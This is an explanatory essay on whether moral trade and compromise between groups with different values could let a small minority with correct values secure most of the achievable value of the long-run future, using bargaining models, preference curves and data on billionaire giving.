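# Whether compromise and trade let a minority with correct values secure most achievable value

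## The argument and the ideas it uses

Moral trade is an exchange that each party accepts because it makes the world better by that party's own moral view. For example, a vegetarian might start giving to the poor in return for a friend giving up meat. Some researchers who think about the long-run future apply this idea on a much larger scale. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, to leave people with enormous resources and very different ideas of what to do with them. Perhaps only a few of those people will have the right ideas. The researchers ask whether those few could still bring about a mostly-great future, one that secures most of the feasible value, by trading with everyone else.

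The main example comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. Most people in the example have fairly ordinary moral views and want a flourishing civilisation, which one galaxy has ample room for. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a world by the sum of wellbeing in it, wherever that wellbeing is. The majority takes the Milky Way, the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, and each group gets a future about as good as it could hope for.

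Suppose the utilitarians start with a claim to 1% of everything, including the Milky Way. They trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of everything else. The majority gives up only things it had little use for and gains the remaining 1% of the galaxy it cares about. The utilitarians go from 1% of what they want to nearly all of it, because one galaxy is such a small part of the total. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik gives star counts of 100 to 400 billion for the Milky Way and about 200 trillion for the Virgo Supercluster around it. Even if settlers never got beyond the supercluster, the Milky Way would hold at most 0.2% of the stars within their reach.

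This case is favorable to compromise and trade because the majority's preferences are satiable (a limited amount of resources satisfies them almost completely) and the minority wants exactly what the majority can spare.

### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Some of the people with power after transformative AI hold the correct values and act on them.
2. Gains from trade exist: at least one arrangement gives each party more, by its own values, than it would have without a deal.
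3. The parties make such deals and keep them.
4. The minority's terms are good enough that the resulting world has most achievable value by the correct values.
5. Threats do not destroy the gains.

If all five hold, the future is mostly great even though most people were wrong about what makes it so.

"Some" in the first premise can mean very few people. MacAskill and Moorhouse include any minority down to about one in a million, with people weighted by the power they hold. A footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* gives this as roughly 8,000 people in today's population. To "act on them", these people must want to promote whatever is in fact good, and must be ready to change course if they learn that it isn't what they thought. A donor who would keep funding a favorite cause after learning that something else mattered more does not count.

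MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a minority with correct values because they doubt that most people would converge on those values. If there are moral facts, the truth would probably strike most people as alien, and those who learned it might not care to act on it. If there are no moral facts, ethics has so many open parameters that people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same values.

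MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't assume that the people with the correct values will simply win. In *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, they set force aside because they see no reason those people would be more likely than anyone else to win a fight. Hoping for a ruler who happens to have the correct values would be risky too, since any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflection, as MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in February 2026. The argument therefore focuses on a world where many actors hold power and the few with correct values can bargain.

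The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it because everyone can gain from trade without the minority securing most achievable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish how much the correct view gains from trade from how valuable the world is, on that view, once trade is over. Only the latter matters in the end. Suppose a minority's position without a deal is worth a millionth of achievable value. A deal that multiplies this a thousandfold is a very large gain, but the world still reaches only a thousandth of achievable value.

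A failure of the fifth premise could do more harm than missing gains or failed deals, which would only make the future much less good than it could have been. A threat is a commitment to do what another party thinks bad in order to win concessions from that party. If enough parties carry out their threats, the world could end up worse than an empty one.

### What "correct" means

Talk of correct values seems to assume that there are moral facts. MacAskill mostly writes as if there are, but he suggests that readers who disagree can take "the correct moral view" to mean the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. In this usage, correct values are the true moral view if there is one, and otherwise the view that the person judging the future would endorse after such reflection.

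The translation keeps the form of the argument, but without moral facts, which minority has the correct values depends on who is judging. An environmentalist and a utilitarian can both make the argument, each counting the other as part of the misguided majority, and neither is making a mistake.

Whether there are moral facts also affects how likely the first premise is to be true. If there are, they might draw people with different starting points towards the same view. If there are none, the judge has to hope that someone powerful, reflecting independently, happens to reach a view very close to the judge's own. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best to produce, and each might then regard the other's ideal future as a waste of most of its resources.

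That last step relies on the claim that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best, and that many that look wonderful fall far short. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defends this claim at length. If it is false, moral trade is much less necessary, because a good future would be likely without it.

### Measuring a future

Saying that a future has "most" of achievable value requires a scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse define theirs using gambles. They set the value of extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no morally valuable successor, at 0. They set the best feasible future at 1. This is a future that goes exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of what a well-informed observer would think possible.

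Now take some other future, F, and compare having F for certain with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. At some value of *p* the two are equally good. That value is the score:

The value of a future F, written *v*(F), is the number *p* for which F is exactly as good as a gamble with chance *p* of the best feasible future and chance 1 − *p* of extinction.

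A mostly-great future scores above 0.5, so it is better than a 50-50 chance of either the best feasible future or extinction. A near-best future scores above 0.9. Futures worse than extinction score below 0.

Each moral view has its own scale for valuing futures. Suppose the majority in the galaxy example took everything, built its civilisation in the Milky Way and left the rest empty. That future would score close to 1 by the majority's values and close to 0 by the utilitarians' values. Dividing the galaxies scores close to 1 on both scales.

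On this scale, if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that near-best futures are a narrow target, one should hope for a gamble with a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem marvellous. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They also distinguish hoping for the gamble from choosing it, since a person can think it better and still think it wrong to impose on everyone else. A reader who wouldn't hope for it is in effect scoring those marvellous futures at about 0.6 or more, and so disagrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how much is at stake.

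In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse warned against picturing futures with a tiny fraction of achievable value as hollow. Such a future could be wildly better than the present, and all the joy in it would be real. Going from 10% to 20% of achievable value is also worth as much as going from 45% to 55%, so the halfway mark has no special significance. The fourth premise is therefore a matter of degree, and a compromise that secured only 30% would still be worth a great deal.

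Some moral views don't fit on the scale, which requires that any two prospects be comparable and that the comparisons obey the other standard axioms of expected utility theory (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms). If someone thinks that neither of two futures is better and that they aren't equally good either, they can't give every future a number. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly leave such views aside, without calling them unreasonable.

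### Pareto improvement and disagreement point

The philosopher Toby Ord graphs the economics of the argument in *Moral Trade* (2015). He gives each option open to two parties a pair of numbers, (*c*₁, *c*₂), for how choiceworthy it is by the first party's moral view and by the second's. A move from one option to another is a Pareto improvement if it raises at least one number and lowers neither. An option is Pareto optimal if no available option is a Pareto improvement on it.

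One point on the graph, the disagreement point, is the outcome if the parties do not trade. Free parties will agree only to options that improve on this point for both of them. Giving the utilitarians every galaxy, including the Milky Way, might well be Pareto optimal, since any change would take something from them. But the majority would do better without that deal, so it would refuse. Which of the acceptable options the parties choose depends on how they negotiate, and Ord notes that they may lose a good part of the possible gains while negotiating.

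In Tomasik's own numerical example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wild habitat. The two sides race to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner imposes its values on the whole reachable future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the disagreement point is (50, 50). But the ecologists care more about species diversity and big, majestic animals than about huge numbers of termites. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this compromise at about 60, which would make it a Pareto improvement on the race.

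His disagreement point is a fight, whereas in the galaxy example above it was a peaceful division in which each group kept its own share. A utilitarian with linear preferences, who values twice the resources twice as much, is indifferent between a 1% chance of everything and a certain 1% of everything. A majority with satiable preferences would mind a 1% risk of losing everything much more than the certain loss of 1% of the galaxies, which would hardly matter to it. It therefore has more reason to bargain when the alternative is a war than when its share is safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the general point that the result of any bargain depends heavily on who has power and on what would happen without agreement.

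A Pareto improvement is also an improvement only according to the values of the parties to it. Two groups with mistaken values can make a deal that both prefer but that makes the world worse by the correct values. Ord sets this possibility aside for most of his paper, but anyone assessing the future as a whole has to consider it.

### Where the argument came from

In July 2013, Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering and expected people with other goals to hold most of the power, argued that someone in his position should seek compromise early. Each side's share would depend on its chance of winning, not on anyone's sense of fairness. He also thought the reachable universe would be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes set out. He quotes a similar idea from Ord, who proposed in 2008 that charities on opposite sides of the gun and abortion debates cancel out part of their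 funds and give that money to a cause both support.

Ord's 2015 paper set out the theory of moral trade, mostly for individuals. His definition is a little wider than the one used here, because it also covers a vegetarian who pays someone to stop eating meat.

In August 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse again applied the idea at the cosmic scale. They asked how much of achievable value compromise could secure, a harder question than Tomasik's of whether it beats fighting. Like him, they imagine the bargaining happening before people settle space widely, so the parties would mostly trade claims to resources nobody has yet reached. In their summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill calls compromise the most likely way to get close to the best future, though far from guaranteed.

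In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments in the essay later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10%. These figures are considered guesses, not the output of a model. They are also averages, so an estimate of about 7% could mean a one-in-fourteen chance of the best feasible future, with nearly worthless futures otherwise, or the certainty of a future at 7%.

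Even so, the guesses affect what MacAskill thinks people should work on. If humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and surviving would secure 10% of the value of the best feasible future, then removing all risk to survival would add 2% of that value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72%.

The 5 to 10% figure excludes s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. MacAskill calls this omission "a big caveat". Moorhouse has since explained that the series omits such futures to keep its argument focused, and that neither author thinks they are very unlikely or safe to ignore. On a scale where extinction is zero, these futures have negative value, so including them would lower the average.

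## Where the gains from trade between value systems come from

Ord gives an example of a trade between two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals as much as she can. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help people in poor countries, but he doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian, and Victoria agrees to start giving 1% of her income to fight global poverty. Either of them can end the deal at any time.

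Neither has persuaded the other of anything. Victoria already cared somewhat about poverty and gave about $100 a year, but she wouldn't have given 1% of her income for that cause alone. She agrees because Paul's change of diet roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering. Paul gives up a small convenience and gets several hundred dollars a year for the cause he cares about. The deal works because 1% of Victoria's income is more than the least Paul would accept for giving up meat and less than the most she would pay. If Paul had cared about animals as much as Victoria does, he would already have given up meat and had nothing to offer her.

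Gains can also come from opponents agreeing to stop working against each other, as in Ord's proposal for opposed gun charities to cancel out part of their funds. Two donors on opposite sides of the gun debate can do the same by each sending $1,000 to Oxfam, which both support, instead of to their own side's campaign. They don't have to agree on how effective the campaigns are. Suppose each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then thinks the two campaign donations together would achieve as much as an unopposed $500 for their own side. The alternative is $2,000 for Oxfam, so both should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

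### Compromise in place of a contest

Tomasik applies similar reasoning to a contest for the whole future. His deep ecologists and animal welfarists both did better by compromising than by racing at even odds, and the same can hold when one side is much stronger. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, and each side again values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. Without a deal, the race is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. For illustration, Tomasik supposes that the best available compromises lie on the curve

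*E* = 100 − *W*²/100,

where *E* is what a compromise is worth to the ecologists and *W* what it is worth to the welfarists. A compromise worth 30 to the welfarists is then worth 91 to the ecologists, so the weaker side gains 10 points and the stronger side 11. Any compromise on the curve worth between 20 and about 44.7 to the welfarists leaves neither side worse off than the race would.

These gains come from the shape of the curve. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 20 points lowers the ecologists' score by only 4, because the welfarists can start with the animals the ecologists would miss least. Raising them from 80 to 100 lowers it by 36. If each point gained by one side took one point from the other, the curve would be a straight line. The expected result of the race would lie on that line, so no compromise could improve on it for both sides.

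In a footnote, Tomasik imagines one group that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, with the first twice as likely to win a race between them. If both have linear preferences, a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third would spare them the losses of racing but bring no other gain. Some agents might even prefer to race, though Tomasik thinks they are rare. For someone who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, a 50% chance of getting all the matter, *M*, is worth *M*²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only *M*²/4.

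Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, as they did for the majority in the galaxy example. Tomasik compares compromise in these cases to insurance. For example, an egoist who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself needs only a tiny share of the universe, and a deal can guarantee her that share.

### Why one uniform resource leaves nothing to trade

The comparison with insurance works only while there is a risk to remove. Suppose instead that everyone's property is secure and that there is one kind of resource, whose units are interchangeable for every purpose. The majority owns 99 units and the minority owns 1. The majority's preferences are satiable, and its first ten units give it nearly everything it wants.

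Diminishing returns make the majority's loss from giving up the other 89 units small, but they don't give it a reason to accept that loss. The minority can offer only units of the same resource, so any exchange that leaves the minority with more units leaves the majority with fewer and gives it nothing in return. A generous majority might still give the units away, but that would not be a trade.

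This is easy to miss because in an everyday sale, such as a rich person selling a painting she hardly looks at, the seller gets money that buys other things. In a world with one uniform resource, there is nothing else to buy. The minority could still offer to change its own behavior, as Paul did, or agree to use its unit in a way that both sides value (a hybrid good). If it does neither and there is no uncertainty, the two sides have no reason to trade.

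*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) includes a case with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, and finds that the gains from trade can be very large. Reaching a deal then matters far more to the parties than getting a bigger share of it, which the paper relates to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia". This does not contradict the earlier point, because without a deal each party spends what it controls only on its own values, so each has something to offer the other.

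Suppose two groups each own one region of space, and each wants a presence in both. A group's value is the square root of its share of the first region plus the square root of its share of the second. A group that owns all of one region and none of the other has a value of 1. If the groups swap half of one region for half of the other, each has √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. Diminishing returns make this trade worthwhile only because they apply to each region separately, so more of the first region is no substitute for some of the second.

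### Which differences would survive

Most trade today has little to do with differences in values. Ord's example is two charity directors who exchange a car for a website redesign. They may have different moral views, but they trade because they need different things, so he doesn't count the exchange as moral trade.

Many of these ordinary reasons could disappear in an advanced society. In the dialogue *The Point of Trade*, one speaker removes reasons for trade one at a time. He imagines a society where everyone has the same tastes, switches between tasks without any loss, teleports to wherever the raw materials are and is born with the same talents. People there would still trade, because practice makes a miner better at mining. He concludes that trade has lost its point only when people can also download one another's skills for free, and a closing note adds that two more conditions are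 needed. A society with transformative AI might come close to some of this, since a digital worker's skills could be copied. People also trade because they have different expectations, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that investors with superintelligent advisers would disagree less often about the future.

The remaining source of gains is differences in what people want, which the same speaker considers a minor source of wealth. He argues that swapping apples for oranges only moves a fixed stock of fruit around. He is right that the swap makes no more fruit, but the gains could be much larger between groups with different ideas of a good future. People who prefer apples to oranges don't usually value them a thousand times more, while these groups might disagree by that much or more about what a distant star is worth.

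In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse list four differences they expect to remain even in a technologically mature society. The first is in which resources people want. Some groups might want rocky planets at a habitable distance from their star, while others want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. In an example from Tomasik, one group needs planets for the iron and carbon to make steel paperclips, and another needs stars to power simulations full of flourishing lives. Each would trade some of what it has for some of what the other has.

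People also care about places, as the majority in the galaxy example cares about the Milky Way. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay that proposes a similar division by distance, points out that some attachments can't be transferred to another place, since a believer who cares about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges won't accept a replica elsewhere. A group can sell the right to settle a galaxy without shipping anything, so distance doesn't rule out this kind of trade, even if hauling goods between galaxies would cost more than making them locally.

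The third difference is how soon people want things. A group that discounts the future by 2% a year values a unit of resources 500 years from now at about one twenty-thousandth of a unit today. A group that doesn't discount would gladly buy at that price. Patient people can also increase their share of the world's resources by saving while others spend, but this is slow, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the important decisions may come too early for it to work. Trade could be much quicker, but the seller has to be truly indifferent to the later period. *Stratified Utopia* considers giving ordinary human wants the first million years and more expansive values everything after that. It rejects the idea partly because people who want only a little may still want it to last, and their descendants would have to give up the Earth when the million years ended.

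The last difference is in attitudes to risk. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, so a group that dislikes risk could sell its claim to that galaxy to a group that doesn't mind it.

All four are differences, and similar values can leave less room for a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both care most about worship but have different gods. Either could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other, because the two believers want the same resources for incompatible purposes.

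### An example with two resources

When groups value resources differently, trade can turn a small holding into a large one. In a simple example, there are 100 nearby units of resources and 10,000 distant ones. The minority owns 1% of each, or 1 nearby unit and 100 distant ones, and values all units equally. The majority owns the rest and values a distant unit one-thousandth as much as a nearby one.

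The majority would therefore give up as many as 1,000 distant units for one more nearby unit. If the minority trades its one nearby unit for that many, it ends up with 1,100 distant units out of 10,100 units in all. By its own values, its share of the total rises from 1% to about 10.9%. The majority is exactly as well off as before by its own values, because its original 99 nearby and 9,900 distant units were worth 99 + 9.9 = 108.9, and its new 100 nearby and 8,900 distant units are worth 100 + 8.9 = 108.9.

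Now suppose the majority values a distant unit at only 0.0001 of a nearby one. It would then trade 10,000 distant units for one nearby unit, but it has only 9,900. The minority can get all of them for 0.99 of its nearby unit and ends up with about 99% of everything.

| Value of a distant unit to the majority (nearby unit = 1) | Distant units the minority can buy | Minority's final share of all units |
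|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.9% |
| 0.0001 | 9,900 (all of them) | 99.0% |

The minority's gains are limited by how much it has to trade. If the majority values distant units at a hundredth of nearby ones, trade only doubles the minority's share. Even at a thousandth, the majority's distant units are together worth 9.9 nearby units to it, and the minority has only one nearby unit to offer. To buy them all at that valuation, the minority would have to start with about 9.1% of everything.

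Very small minorities do badly for the same reason. A group that starts with one millionth of each resource can multiply its share a hundredfold when the majority's valuation is 0.0001, but it still ends up with only 0.01% of the total. Such a small group could buy nearly everything only if the majority were almost completely indifferent to distant resources.

The example also assumes that the minority gets the whole benefit of the deal. If the majority held out for ten times its lowest price, so that the nearby unit bought only 100 distant ones, the minority would finish with 2% instead of 10.9%. The minority must also already own something nearby, and the majority must not care what happens on the units it sells. A majority that wanted distant space left untouched would charge more, as would one with other potential buyers. *Stratified Utopia* mentions misaligned AI systems with expansive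 goals, which would drive up the price of distant space.

A less obvious assumption is that the majority values its hundredth nearby unit as much as its first. If 99 nearby units already gave it almost everything it wanted, one more might be worth only 0.01 to it. The minority would then get 10 distant units for its nearby unit instead of 1,000, unless the majority's interest in distant units had fallen too. So a majority that is easy to satisfy will not always offer much for another nearby unit. How much it offers depends on how much more it wants that unit than a distant one, given what it already has.

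The majority must also keep placing a low value on distant resources until the deal is done. *Stratified Utopia* reports from introspection that the part of its author that likes weekend parties wouldn't care if the universe were ten times larger, but he admits that people might feel differently when the decision is real. They might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and so end up competing for galaxies they have no personal use for. They might also want more galaxies than their neighbors, although he expects status to depend more on price than on quantity, and distant galaxies would be cheap. He gives a future divided by distance only about a 5% chance. That future also depends on the two kinds of values having comparable influence and on the division lasting. In the two-resource example, if the majority came to value distant units at 0.001 instead of 0.0001, the minority's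 final share would fall from 99% to 10.9%, even though the majority would still be nearly indifferent to those units.

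## How much depends on whether preferences can be satisfied

The two-resource example assumed a fixed value for how much the majority wanted a distant unit. In practice, that would depend on how quickly the majority's wants were satisfied. The same is true of the minority, which might get nearly all or almost none of what it wants from a small share of the universe.

### Linear and satiable preferences

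Let *x* be the share of all available resources that goes to the use a group thinks best. For a group with linear preferences, the value of the future on a scale from 0 to 1 is

*L*(*x*) = *x*.

Satiable preferences can take many forms, but a simple one is

*S*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + *k*),

where *k* is the share that gives the group half of what it wants. The table sets *k* at 0.001%, or one part in 100,000, purely as an illustration.

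| Share of resources | Value with linear preferences | Value with satiable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 9.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 90.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | almost 100% |

Going from 0.1% of the resources to all of them adds one percentage point for the satiable group and 99.9 for the linear group.

### The four combinations

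Suppose a minority with the correct values has 1% of the power and everyone else has 99%. To isolate the effect of preferences, suppose also that there is one uniform resource and that each group's favorite use of it is worthless to the other.

What trade can achieve then depends on what would happen without it. If everyone's share is secure, the groups have nothing to exchange, and the minority gets whatever its own 1% is worth. If the alternative is a winner-take-all fight that the minority has a 1% chance of winning, a deal can remove the risk. The table shows the most that this minority, or a minority of one in a million, could get from such a deal, assuming everyone else accepts anything slightly better than fighting. All figures are percentages of achievable value.

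| Correct values | Everyone else's values | 1% minority, secure shares | 1% minority, best deal to avoid a fight | One in a million, secure shares | One in a million, best deal to avoid a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | Satiable | 99.9% | almost 100% | 9.1% | 99.99% |
| Satiable | Linear | 99.9% | 99.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Linear | Satiable | 1% | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 9.1% |
| Linear | Linear | 1% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

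If the correct values are satiable, a 1% minority with a secure share hardly needs trade, because it can build nearly everything it wants with its own resources, whatever the others do with theirs. It still has a lot to gain from avoiding a fight, which would give it only a 1% chance of getting what it wants. A majority with linear preferences loses nothing by guaranteeing the minority 1% of the resources instead of fighting. The two could even agree on 0.01%, which would leave both better off than fighting.

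A satiable minority of one in a million is in a weaker position, because its own share gives it only 9.1% of achievable value. If the others are satiable too, they may give up a lot to avoid even a tiny risk of losing everything. If their preferences are linear, they will give up each extra unit of resources only for something they value at least as much.

When the correct values are linear and everyone else's are satiable, trade can greatly increase the minority's share. If the majority has a 99% chance of winning a fight over all the resources, that chance is worth about 0.99 to it, and so is a guaranteed 0.1% of the resources. It would therefore give up the other 99.9% to avoid the fight. Against a minority of one in a million, the majority is so unlikely to lose that it would give up only about 9%. That is 90,000 times what the minority started with, but still far short of most achievable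 value.

If shares are secure, the linear minority in this simplified world stays at 1%. The result was much better in the galaxy example because the utilitarians could offer part of the Milky Way.

### Why two linear groups gain so little

If both groups have linear preferences, one scores *x* in the simplified world and the other scores 1 − *x*, so their scores add up to 1 however the resources are divided. As with Tomasik's paperclips and staples, a deal can save only what the fighting would have destroyed.

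The groups could still gain from a hybrid good. Suppose some use of resources scores *h* on both value systems, where each group's favorite use scores 1 by its own values and 0 by the other's. The minority hands over its whole share, *m*, and in return the majority switches some resources to the hybrid use. Each unit switched costs the majority 1 − *h*, so the minority's payment covers at most *m*/(1 − *h*) units. The minority's final score is then at most

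*m* × *h* / (1 − *h*).

A minority with a starting share of 1% gains nothing from a hybrid that scores 0.5. A hybrid that scores 0.8 raises the minority's result to 4% of achievable value, and one that scores 0.9 raises it to 9%. To reach half of achievable value, the minority needs a hybrid that scores about 0.98, meaning it is about 98% as good on each view as that view's best use of resources.

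MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that two linear views would often have such a hybrid, because each view probably has a very specific best use of resources. If threats could be prevented, they think compromise would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views. Compromise might still succeed there through minor values that many people share, but bargaining over each group's main goal would gain the minority little.

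### How little a satiable view needs

The value of *k* above was arbitrary, but *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives figures that fit it. The paper considers a future with "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can. Digital minds might do this because they are easy to copy, think thousands of times faster or feel more intense pleasure. Total utilitarians would give such minds everything, which would be a disaster for humans.

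Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They estimate that the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything by total utilitarian standards, and that it may be more than 90% as desirable as giving humans everything from an ordinary human perspective.

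The utilitarian figure follows from simple arithmetic if wellbeing rises in proportion to resources. The human figure is a judgement, which they base on how much richer digital minds would make the world. It seems reasonable if the resources are all the galaxies within reach. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that there are about 20 billion of these, so 0.01% would be two million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 people alive today.

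Still, not every view with diminishing returns would give such a high figure. Suppose someone thinks each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. Accepting 0.01% of all resources means giving up four of those increases. They would lose less than 10% of the total value only if it took more than forty tenfold increases to get from a worthless amount to everything.

If the figures are roughly right, satisfying a satiable view takes only a very small share of resources. Since nobody can be sure which moral view is correct, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that views needing so little should get it.

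### Would the very rich still be satiable?

If the correct values are linear, a lot depends on whether other people would still have satiable preferences once they were millions or billions of times richer than people are today.

There is some evidence that most people's wants are limited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. They chose a prize in an imaginary lottery, from $10,000 to $100 billion, with the same odds of winning whichever they chose. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. But some people wanted as much as they could get, and their share ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. These people tended to value power and success, so they may be more common among the powerful than in the general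 population.

People can want the top prize for unselfish reasons. *Most people don't actually want to be millionaires* (Free Malaysia Today, 2022) reports that those who chose it would spend some of the money on the common good. Wanting the top prize also doesn't show that someone has linear preferences, because a person who thinks the second billion is worth far less than the first would still take both if they were free. People who are content with $10 million today have never had the chance to buy another thousand years of life.

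There is also a theoretical reason to expect self-interested wants to run out first. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent a person's preferences as

*U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is what she spends on herself, *y* is what she spends on others, and *f* has diminishing returns. To see how this works, suppose that *U* is ln *x* + 0.001*y*, with spending in millions of dollars. An extra million spent on herself adds about 1/*x*, and an extra million spent on others adds 0.001. She cares so little about others that she spends her first $1 billion entirely on herself. But every dollar after that goes to others, so with $1 trillion she would spend 99.9% of it altruistically.

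This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that the rich will be generous, but less so for the argument from trade. If a person with these preferences bargains while she is poor, she may settle for the goods that meet her own needs, because those matter most to her then. Once she has them, her preferences become linear, meaning that she wants every further unit as much as the last. If her idea of helping others differs from the correct one, she and the minority then both have linear preferences and want the same resources for different things.

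The wants that diminish most slowly as people get more resources might not be altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of himself as possible. Someone else might collect galaxies or build endless shrines to himself. Wants that depend on rank may never be fully satisfied either. A person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than his rival will need another whenever the rival builds one.

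### What billionaires do with their money

If self-interested preferences were quickly satisfied and altruistic ones were not, today's billionaires should already be giving most of their money away, but few are. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year. Their total wealth is about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%, so they give away about 6% of their income.

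The $50 billion estimate is rough. It starts from a figure of $190 billion for total giving in 2022 by people worth more than $30 million. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse assume they also gave about a quarter of the money.

Estimates of giving as a share of wealth, rather than income, are also low. Forbes figures for 2025, reported by Graphic Online, put the lifetime giving of the richest Americans at 4.6% of their wealth, and about 40% of them had given away less than 1%. Fortune (2025) reported that only nine of the 256 signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's fortune, had so far kept it, though signers can also do so in their wills. Some have given much more, including George Soros, who has given away 76% of his net worth, and Warren Buffett, who has given away 30% (Fortune, 2026).

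These figures show that wealth alone doesn't make people very altruistic. They are weaker evidence about whether rich people's preferences can be satisfied. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think giving may be 20% to 50% of what billionaires actually spend. Someone who neither spends nor gives away a fortune might be saving it for a later gift or enjoy controlling companies. But they might have no further use for the money, in which case they would be an ideal trading partner for a minority that could use it.

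### The guess of 10 in N

Even if most people stay satiable and have resources to spare, the minority with the correct values will have to bid for those resources against others, such as people who want to collect galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to whichever preferences have the most slowly diminishing returns. How much a minority with linear preferences gets would then depend on its share of the power held by everyone with linear preferences.

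MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess is that if 1 in *N* people have altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of those with roughly linear preferences. This in effect assumes that one person in ten has linear preferences and that all the altruists are among them.

We can use the guess to estimate what trade would achieve. Suppose everyone has equal power, the satiable nine-tenths sell almost everything to the linear tenth, and each buyer gets an amount proportional to what they already hold. Every linear group's share then grows tenfold. Altruists who were 1 in 100 people end up with 10% of the resources, and altruists who were 1 in 1,000 end up with 1%. To get half, they would have to start as at least 1 in 20 people.

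The guess rests on two opposing considerations and no direct data. Very few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But many more people might come to have linear preferences of some kind, because they reflect with the help of superintelligent AI or because they become so rich that they have satisfied all but their slowest-diminishing wants. Trade with everyone else would only double the minority's share if half of all people ended up with linear preferences, but could multiply it a hundredfold if just 1% did.

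Altruists also disagree with one another, and only those with the correct values count here. If altruists were 1 in 100 people and a fifth of them had the correct values, they would secure about 2% of the resources for those values, rather than the 10% they would secure if all of them had the correct values.

### Are the correct values linear?

Some well-known moral views are clearly linear. Total utilitarianism is one, since at very large scales twice the resources can support about twice as many equally happy people.

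*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) calls views of this type additive, because each life contributes separately to the total. Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, is additive too. So are critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level. On a linear view, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would secure one 20-billionth of achievable value.

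Average utilitarianism looks very different, since its supporters care about average welfare and not about numbers. But its implications depend on who else exists. Suppose there are *Z* individuals whom humanity cannot affect, with average welfare *c*, and humanity adds *n* people with a higher welfare, *w*. The average then rises by

(*w* − *c*) × *n* / (*n* + *Z*).

This is the satiable formula from above, with *Z* in place of *k*. If *Z* is small compared with the population humanity could create, the average soon levels off. If *Z* is far larger than that population, adding twice as many people raises the average by almost twice as much, so the view is linear in practice. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this background population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with a critical-level view. They prove the same for variable-value views, on which extra lives add less and less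 as the population grows.

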